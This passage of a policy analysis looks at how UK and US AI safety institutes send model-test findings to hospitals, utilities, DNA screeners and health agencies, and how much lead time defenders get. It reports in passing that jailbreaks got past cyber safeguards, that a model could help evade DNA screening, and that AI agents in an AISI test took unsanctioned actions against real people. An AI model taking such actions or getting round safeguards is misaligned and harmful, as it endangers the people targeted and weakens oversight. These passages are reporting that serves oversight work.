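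These events are strong evidence that the government can stop a release and that developers know it, but weaker evidence about the framework, which did not exist until the end of July. Conner also accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to write rules for such cases, including mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

A power to delay releases could help defenders, whatever its legal basis. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 gave hospitals about 12 extra days before most people could use the model. But a security team could use those days well only if somebody told it what the model could do.

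### A clearinghouse for software flaws

The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is the part that comes closest to connecting advanced AI models with the people who run essential services. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the new name of the Defense Department) manage it, and AI developers and operators can join voluntarily. It coordinates the search for software flaws so that several companies don't scan the same program and overwhelm the person who maintains it. Its staff also check that the flaws are real and help get patches out in a sensible order.

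The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is separate from model testing. If CAISI tested a model on real software and the model found a vulnerability, the clearinghouse would be an obvious place to send the details. A finding that a model can take over a simulated network would be much less useful there, because there would be nothing to patch.

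Operators may also struggle to keep track of all the options. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September briefing from the law firm Wiley, describes new federal, state and private schemes for sharing flaws that AI models have found. A large bank can assign someone to follow them all, but at a small utility that person may also have to handle routine IT support.

### ISACs and the proposed AI-ISAC

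Most operators would hear about a new danger from CISA or their sector's ISAC. For example, on 2 July 2026 the water sector's ISAC posted a notice about a new federal system for working with industry, two days after CISA announced it (WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026)).

WaterISAC marked the notice "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it. The label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use worldwide. A green label limits a message to the recipient's community, amber to the recipient's organisation and clients who need it, and red to the individuals who received it. CISA and the ISACs can therefore already warn water companies without publishing the warning, and they could do this with a finding about an AI model as soon as CISA had an unclassified version.

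The scheme depends on trust, because a label is only a request and any recipient can forward an email. An amber warning sent to thousands of people would probably leak eventually, so it would suit general descriptions of an attack better than working code.

ISACs also miss many of the organisations that most need help. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and many of the smaller ones don't belong to an ISAC. State and local governments have their own ISAC, but CISA stopped funding it in September 2025, and the ISAC began charging for membership.

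The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, would lead it, working with CAISI and ONCD. The idea was promising because it would have given CAISI a formal part in a body meant to inform operators. The executive order issued just over ten months later set up Gold Eagle and does not mention the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle could do some of the same work, but it deals with software flaws, and CAISI has no named role in it.

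### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Written alerts are not enough for every purpose. If CISA wants to know whether a new kind of attack would work on a gas pipeline, it has to ask pipeline operators, who will want to speak freely about their weaknesses. From 2006 they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership* describes it as a partnership for sharing information on security risks and ways to reduce them. Its meetings were exempt from some of the openness rules that normally apply when outsiders advise the federal government.

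Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The decision alarmed operators, according to Smart Cities Dive, and some became less willing to talk. The oil and natural gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings with the government until DHS restored legal protections, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

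That example concerns information going from industry to government, so it doesn't show that any federal warning failed to arrive. It could still have made warnings worse, because CISA needs to know which equipment a sector relies on before it can turn a general finding about an AI model into useful advice, and the companies are the best source for that.

DHS took more than 15 months to replace CIPAC, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview during that time. CISA unveiled the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 30 June 2026. CISA manages it and appoints council members from industry, trade associations, and state and local government.

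CyberScoop lists four kinds of council: those for a single sector, those for a region, those for the companies in an industry, and cross-sector councils for emerging threats, including cyber attacks and newly discovered software flaws. A cross-sector council would be a natural place to discuss a worrying test result, since a model that can break into one company's network can probably break into similar networks in other sectors. Officials can close sensitive meetings to the public. DHS wants the councils to review current threats, discuss possible weaknesses and make recommendations, a remit broad enough to include AI models.

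ANCHOR-CI gives the government more control than CIPAC did, according to FDD. That could speed things up, because CISA can set up a council when it needs one. It could also make companies more guarded, especially those that remember how suddenly CIPAC ended.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA, but separate from the agency) lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the government, and protects them from certain lawsuits and public-records requests when they do. It also requires federal agencies to have procedures for promptly sharing indicators with companies, including classified indicators with people who hold a clearance.

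An indicator is a technical detail that helps someone recognise or stop an attack, such as a malicious web address or a method of exploiting a weakness. A transcript of a model breaking into a server would arguably contain several indicators, but a score of 3 out of 10 on a cyber range probably isn't one. The law therefore supports sharing the parts of a test result that are most useful to an engineer, but does little to help people share the general judgement that a certain kind of attack has become easier.

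The law lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports one further lapse. Congress then extended the law to 30 September 2026. In early September, it passed a stopgap funding bill that moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

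Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their associations called the need for renewal "urgent" because of AI threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). A long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

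Industry groups and federal officials warn that companies would share less if the law lapsed. In comments published in *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State argues that even short extensions are harmful. Most of these people want the law renewed, so they have a reason to stress the danger. But the oil and gas sector's reaction to losing CIPAC gives their warning some support, since it shows that companies do hold back when they feel legally exposed.

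A lapse would hinder reports from companies more than warnings from the government. CISA doesn't need protection from lawsuits to send a hospital an alert. But a hospital's lawyers might hesitate to report that an AI agent had broken in, which would make it harder for CISA to tell whether attackers were doing what models do in tests. Renewal wouldn't settle whether CAISI has to warn anyone, because CAISI could still decide that a finding was not an indicator.

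### Old delays and new warnings

Federal warnings had trouble reaching operators before anyone was testing AI models for hacking ability. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 11 methods that 14 agencies used to share cyber threat information with operators. GAO found that long-standing problems, including secrecy and slowness, still hindered sharing. It recommended that CISA assess whether this mix of central and sector-specific methods was the best approach.

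Findings about AI models could easily get stuck in the same places. Suppose the classified benchmark showed that an unreleased model could shut down a type of pump controller. Someone would have to write a version for people without clearances. Intelligence agencies often put a less sensitive summary below a "tear line" so that officials can detach it and share it more widely. CISA would then have to identify which utilities use the controller and what they could do about the threat, and an ISAC would have to send the advice to its members. At any of these stages, an official could have good reason to delay the warning by another week.

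State governments can issue warnings much faster when they rely on public information. In April 2026 California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that anyone could read and share. It said that, according to Anthropic, the model could find unknown software flaws and carry out multi-step attacks. The bulletin could alert a county hospital to an important change, but the state was passing on what Anthropic had chosen to announce, and a developer might announce less next time.

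CAISI's private findings would be most valuable in that situation, particularly if the White House did tell it to stop publishing capability reports, as Hsiao reported. Neither NIST's notice about TRAINS nor the executive order gives an example of such a finding reaching a hospital, bank or utility. That doesn't prove that no sharing occurs, because a classified briefing would leave few traces and a power company that received one would have little reason to advertise it. CAISI could fill part of this gap in the public record, without revealing anything about a particular model, by publishing how many findings it sends to CISA each year and how many of them CISA turns into warnings for operators.

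## What happens to biological and chemical findings

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result by telling British organisations to install patches within hours. If AISI found that a model could talk a beginner through part of making a pathogen, nobody could issue similar advice, because hospitals would have nothing to install and a clear description of the finding could help an attacker. The defenders would be a few public bodies and the companies that make DNA to order, and most of their responses take months or years. There is no public example of AISI or CAISI sending a biological or chemical test result to a defender outside government.

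### How the tests work

The institutes test models on skills that an attacker would need, most of which ordinary scientists also use, because they can't ask a model to help make a weapon and then see whether the weapon works. The fullest public account of these tests is in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

To test knowledge, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By late 2025 the top biology score was roughly 61%, about 60% higher than the experts' average.

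AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. An AI grader scores each one out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked the grading by testing some protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

The troubleshooting results are probably more worrying, because laboratory work often goes wrong and a beginner working in secret has nobody to ask. Experts scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, and the best model scored about 83%. In mid-2025, a model also beat experts for the first time on two of three tasks that involved diagnosing problems from photographs.

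These tests all compare a model with an expert, but a health agency would care more about how much the model helps a beginner. AISI therefore asked non-experts to write a protocol for a virology procedure, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds can make an effect sound bigger than it is, but this one would still be large if, say, 20% of the internet group had succeeded. About 54% of the AI group would then have succeeded, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

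### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Having a good protocol doesn't make somebody good at laboratory work. AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates for these studies. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because careful people may ask the model more questions.

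*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory. The models did not give the novices a clear advantage. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

That result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which held the novices back along with their lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same kind of work. A repeat of the trial might come out differently, although a beginner with perfect instructions can still ruin an experiment.

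Even a strong laboratory result would leave much of the danger unmeasured, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, complete every other stage, and avoid attracting attention for weeks or months. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from estimating real-world risk.

### Newer results from 2026

AISI published two biological studies on 26 October 2026. One of them, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), concerns specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures. Some developers withhold parts of these models to prevent misuse. AISI and the nonprofit SecureBio built ReproBAIT, a test of whether a general AI agent can recreate such a model from limited public information. If it can, withholding those parts gives less protection than the developer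 hoped.

The second study tested a safeguard for open-weight protein models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the models' training data. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but did about as well as before on other proteins. Further training on the missing virus families restored the lost ability, and the computing time cost only about $80 even for the largest models. This matters because, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights.

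Both studies are useful to developers of biological AI tools, who can change what they release, but neither gives a health agency a new estimate of how much a chatbot helps a novice.

CAISI's main biological result of the year came from its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The model answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The graders did not check whether it answered correctly. The answers are unlikely to be nonsense, because GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. CAISI did not measure whether the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

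Neither institute appears to have published a full report on an American model's biological abilities since late 2024, when their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 covered biology as well as cyber attacks. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 focused on cyber, according to NIST. AISI's blog posts about a single named model have mostly concerned cyber attacks or the model's own misbehaviour. AISI may be testing biology just as often and publishing less of that work, which would make sense given the hazard, but outsiders can't check whether this is so.

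### Who could use a finding

| Possible recipient | What it could do | Documented contact with an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), UK | Judge how serious a threat is and advise ministers | AISI partner |
| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Watch for outbreaks; prepare tests and treatments | None described publicly |
| US Energy Department laboratories | Check a finding with their own specialists | Ten were founding members of TRAINS |
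| US National Institutes of Health | Fund research on vaccines and treatments | Founding member of TRAINS |
| Companies that screen DNA orders | Refuse or report a suspicious order | NIST will test them; no described link to CAISI's model tests |

AISI says its Chem-Bio team shares findings directly with leading AI companies, UK officials and allied governments. The officials probably include some scientists at Dstl, since Dstl and AISI are partners, and could include some at UKHSA. AISI has not described what these scientists receive. DNA companies and hospitals would not fit any of the three groups.

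The UK Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new nonprofit laboratory on 24 October, as part of an initiative that includes UKHSA, Dstl and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. The laboratory will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, much of it as credits for using their models. The announcement compares the laboratory's staffing and independence with AISI's but sets out no arrangement for AISI to send the laboratory test results.

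The US AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to lead evaluations together with agencies that have biological expertise, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the plan. Some of that expertise is in the Energy Department's laboratories, which also produce their own findings. In 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how AI helps with biological tasks, the Durango Herald reported. Los Alamos later ran a pilot study on its own employees, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Mach, 2025). Staff with no laboratory experience attempted a routine exercise with bacteria, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. A laboratory that can run such studies doesn't have to wait for CAISI's scores and can judge them better.

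The health side of TRAINS looks weaker. The National Institutes of Health, a founding member, mainly funds and carries out research. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks, was not a founding member. It may have joined since or hear about results from colleagues elsewhere in the health department, but there is no public account of either.

There is better evidence that CAISI receives biological information than that it shares it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a briefing for CAISI staff who work on biological standards. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposed that CAISI and TRAINS evaluate specialised biological design tools. It also warned that proposed budget cuts threatened the expertise this would need.

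### The companies that screen DNA orders

Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers check who the customer is and use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. These checks are one of the few ways a private company could stop a biological attack early.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new DNA screening policy. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, researchers with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. The software will send flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse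 any job that the screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST already runs a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Under the new policy, NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening by trying to get past it. If CAISI found that a model could disguise a dangerous order, its staff could tell colleagues elsewhere in NIST, who could add the method to the tests that every verified screener has to pass. Hundreds of suppliers might benefit without CAISI contacting any of them. But this route is an inference from the organisation chart, and it is unclear whether anyone plans to use it.

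The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Covering every supplier would take a new law, which NTI wants Congress to pass. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

### When a biological finding can lead to a repair

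A hospital can patch or disconnect a vulnerable server, but it has no such defence against a new pathogen. It depends on UKHSA or the CDC to recognise the outbreak, and on others to have developed a test and a treatment. Prevention can be slow. The new screening policy appeared 15 months after its deadline and takes full effect in October 2027.

Screening software is an important exception, because its flaws can be reported privately and patched, much like those in a web browser. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software missed them, and they warned its makers privately before publishing the work in 2025. The makers then patched their products. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four of the patched tools on redesigned proteins whose DNA had been cut into short pieces. Two reliably detected pieces as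 short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

A recent test by SecureBio found problems in two places at once. It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and measured among other things whether the model could help somebody get an order past commercial screening software. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. Another version, with only its outer filters switched off, refused just 2.1% of these requests, when earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

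| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It reports preliminary findings to OpenAI |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, one of which fixes the refusals |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

OpenAI repaired its part of the problem within a week of the preliminary findings. The full production version had refused every such request throughout, so the repair added a second layer of protection. But the 69.8% score is also evidence about the screening software, which only its makers can improve. SecureBio did not say in its summary whether it had told them. SecureBio is not a government body, but AISI would face the same choice about whom to tell.

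An attacker who wants to make a chemical weapon has to buy ingredients, so suppliers can watch for odd purchases. British businesses that sell certain poisons and ingredients for explosives must already report suspicious transactions. But many of these ingredients also have ordinary industrial uses. If an attack happens, hospitals may need the right antidote within minutes. AISI's published chemistry scores are too general for suppliers to work out which purchases to question, and it is not publicly known whether AISI tells suppliers or their regulators anything more.

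### One finding and three audiences

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it raises the share of novices who complete one stage of work with viruses from 20% to 40%. This example, including its figures, is invented. The developer would receive the test transcripts and try to make the model refuse requests for help with that work.

A DNA screener can do little with the finding unless this stage involves ordering DNA. If it does, AISI could warn the screener in confidence that inexperienced customers may now be able to do more with what they buy, so checks on customers matter more. AISI wouldn't need to identify the stage or repeat the model's advice. It would have to be more specific if the model had also helped people disguise their orders. The makers of the screening software would then need the sequences that got through, shared under strict controls, to fix the gap.

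A health agency would need the size of the effect, how certain AISI is, the broad type of virus, and the difficult stages that remain. It would also want to know when the developer plans to release the model and whether anyone will be able to download it. It could then check that its laboratories can identify such viruses quickly and that existing treatments would work. It wouldn't need the protocol, although a few specialists with security clearance might ask for transcripts to check AISI's interpretation. One result of this size probably wouldn't justify a new vaccine stockpile, but it could be a good reason to review the existing one sooner.

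The public could be told that an AI model had doubled novices' success at one part of laboratory work in a controlled test, that other parts remained difficult, and what the developer had changed. AISI has already published something a little more specific, since it named the procedure behind its 4.7 figure. Most people couldn't use this information to protect themselves, but members of Congress could ask why the screening policy still doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a university could review who has keys to its laboratories.

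Telling a health agency about a finding achieves little if nobody has decided what the agency should do in response. Panjabi (2026, *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. For example, AISI and UKHSA could agree that any test in which a model doubles novices' success at a listed stage starts a review within two weeks. They could publish that rule while keeping the list of stages secret.

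## Whether findings arrive before attackers have the capability

A hospital needs early warning to prepare for a dangerous new AI ability. Its lead time is the date attackers can obtain the ability minus the date the hospital receives a usable warning. If the warning arrives on 1 April and a downloadable model with the ability comes out on 1 June, the lead time is 61 days. If the warning arrives on 15 June instead, the lead time is minus 14 days, and criminals may already be using the model.

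Findings reach defenders at different times. The NCSC may learn of one in a meeting, a bank from AISI's website, and a small clinic months later from its regulator. Attackers also gain a capability at different times, since some can misuse a closed model while others have to wait for one they can download. Lead times calculated from public dates assume that a defender reads the institutes' publications on the day they appear, and most defenders probably have less time than that.

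### Where the time goes before a warning

An institute has to complete four steps before it can warn anyone, and each adds delay. It has to get access to the model, run the tests, clear the result, and publish it or send it to someone. Clearing the result means checking it for mistakes and removing anything that would help an attacker or expose a developer's secrets.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to Constantin, and published the results on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model. The public warning therefore came 21 days after testing began and 18 days after it ended. Halving the time between testing and publication would have warned defenders nine days sooner, while halving the testing time would have gained them only a day or two.

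AISI hasn't explained how it spent the 18 days. Some of the delay was probably worthwhile, because AISI had to finish a technical report and the NCSC had to write advice to go with it. The access delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI must have had some version of the model before 10 November, but it is unclear for how long.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the best public estimate of the open-weight lag. It found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

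AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with a closed one that did roughly as well, and counted the months between their release dates. The four-month figure comes from a set of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

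AISI treated the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. One result on the range also doesn't fit the headline finding. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest cyber models, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was more than seven months. This matters little to defenders, since attackers can use whichever open model is best.

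Attackers might do better than the study suggests, because AISI didn't tune the open models for the tests and an attacker could. Some of these models are also cheap to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Evidence on this came soon afterwards, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. The release came between 116 and 146 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, near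 the short end of AISI's range.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call a rival's model dangerous. A more independent estimate of the lag is slightly longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. Part of the difference may come from the end date used to measure the lag. AISI counts up to the open model's release, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compared the best open model available in late October with closed models from six to seven months before.

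### Lead times in 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 13 April AISI had reported that the model could complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 was apparently the first open-weight model to do the same, and Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A security team that read AISI's report on the day it appeared therefore had 15 weeks before anyone could download a model with this ability.

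The gap between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 was 111 days, a little less than the shortest lag AISI measured. Kimi K3 finished the range less often than Mythos Preview, so it had not really caught up, and the shorter gap doesn't mean that the lag had shrunk. But a defender should probably plan around the first success.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave much less notice. AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. Moonshot AI had already made the model available through its own service on 16 July, a week before the assessment, with the weak safeguards that NIST described.

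The four delays took seven days in total, so the institutes could hardly have been much faster. The warning about GLM-5.3 came even later, when CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, at least 17 days after the model's release.

| Ability or model | Public warning | When attackers could get it | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones | 13 April 2026 | 27 July 2026, planned download of Kimi K3 | 105 days |
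| Kimi K3 as a download | 23 July 2026 | 27 July 2026, planned | 4 days |
| Kimi K3 through its developer's service | 23 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | Minus 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 17 September 2026 | August 2026 | Minus 17 to minus 47 days |
| Solving Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | 17 March to 17 June 2027, if the lag holds | 106 to 198 days |

A hospital that waits for a report on a downloadable model will usually be too late. The useful warning is the report on the first closed model with the same capability, even if criminals can't get that model. In April, the Mythos Preview result was easy to dismiss because Anthropic was restricting access to the model.

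The last row of the table is a projection. The NCSC expects open models to reach similar cyber ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra narrows the window to between mid-March and mid-June. The window could open as early as late February, four months after 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart were already ranking the older GPT-6 Astra, which also solved Zero Energy. But the models had to do original research to solve Zero Energy, which may be harder to copy and could delay open models. A hospital that plans to be ready by the end of 2027 could be nine months late.

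Some people thought that by the summer it was already too late for findings to reach defenders before attackers had the capability. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about the speed of AI cyber threats. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. The test results didn't quite support this at first, because GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, got only about a third of the way through the cyber range The Last Ones on average. But Kimi K3 completed the range within weeks, which supported Uren's argument.

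### Attackers who don't wait for a download

Every positive lead time in the table depends on attackers waiting for open weights, which some don't need to do. GPT-5.5, a closed model, could complete The Last Ones in the spring, and AISI had found a jailbreak that got past the model's cyber safeguards. A criminal who found a similar jailbreak before OpenAI fixed it could have had this capability within weeks of the April warning, which would cut the 105-day lead time to a small fraction of that.

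Safeguards have since improved but can still be bypassed. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, letting about one in 12 through, compared with a 59% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, so an attacker would find it harder to finish a long intrusion than to get a single answer.

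Criminals can also buy access to closed models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described attackers combining automated hacking programs with either cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which software uses a model, and a reseller can let customers use a closed model under somebody else's account.

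On the other hand, attackers need time to turn a capable model into a working operation. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which it dated to September. By this measure, AISI's April warning came about five months before the rise.

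That is encouraging, but it isn't a clear test of the warning. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses with tools that offered nothing new, so they may not have used the abilities AISI had measured. It also said organisations could have prevented nearly all of this activity by following established good practice. A company that acted on the April advice would presumably have been much safer in November, although no published figures compare companies that did and didn't act on it.

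### The White House request

AISI can't give early warning about a model it hasn't tested. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico's report of 24 September, summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the story the next day.

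A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

Four models were involved, according to press reports:

| Model | Who could use it | Position at AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Selected US organisations | Anthropic did not provide it |
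| Claude Opus 5.5 | The public, from 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release |
| GPT-6 Sol | The public, from 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release |
| GPT-6 Luna | The public, from 22 September | Reportedly withheld before release |

Anthropic said it was working with the US government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more US and foreign partners as quickly as possible. Neither company publicly explained its decision about AISI. Kelly described the three September launches as the institute's second setback that month, after Mythos 5.1.

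On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI probably lost access for longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra seven days before its release. If that is typical, AISI lost about a week's head start on each of the three public models, and with it the chance to brief the NCSC before launch day. It could still have tested the public versions afterwards, but only with their safeguards on. It did not have that option for Mythos 5.1, and this gap was more serious because Anthropic had judged the model too sensitive for general release, or at least had agreed to treat it that way.

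The practical loss in cyber testing may have been smaller, because AISI had separately paused its highest-risk cyber tests until around the end of September. It probably couldn't have run them on the September models before launch even if the companies had delivered the models on time. There is no public evidence that the request kept any particular warning from reaching a British defender.

The American reasoning also has a weakness, because hospitals in Leeds and Ohio run much of the same software and AISI finding a problem early would have helped protect both. When the two countries review a model one after the other, the second waits longer for access while the first tests. The two governments could avoid most of this added delay by testing at the same time, or by having CAISI send AISI its results the day it gets them. It is not publicly known whether CAISI shared its results that quickly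 in September.

### A disclosure within a week

In the summer of 2026, AISI quickly published a warning about its own tests. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and staff traced it to AI agents that were targeting real people during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* states that staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI told the public seven days later, on 4 August.

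In those seven days AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Before publishing, it notified the online platform where most of the activity had taken place, helped remove what the agents had left behind, and worked with the platform to notify affected users. It found that no real-world harm had resulted, partly because a person reviewing the agents' work had refused to approve it.

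The report also named the two models responsible and their developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. So AISI can name a company's model in an unflattering report within a week, at least in an emergency. It is unclear whether AISI needed the companies' agreement. It had unusual freedom to disclose the facts, because they concerned its own systems and mistakes.

Even this quick warning came after the agents had started targeting people. The activity began on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it. AISI acknowledged that live monitoring, which it has since introduced, could have caught the problem sooner. It didn't say when it contacted each affected person, though that date mattered most to them.

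For everyone else, the report was an early warning, because AISI had seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The report advised organisations to check external contributions to their software carefully, which a company could start doing the same day.

### How long repairs take

A lead time of 105 days is more than enough for some jobs and far too short for others. An office can update its browsers in a day. Separating a waterworks' office network from its control network might take a few months, if the money is available. A hospital scanner may stay in use for ten years or more, and the hospital usually has to wait for a new budget to replace one whose software is out of date.

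Organisations are also too slow at routine patching. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of security incidents, found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect company networks to the internet, and completely fixed only about 54% of them over the year. By contrast, the NCSC warned in May 2025 that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days.

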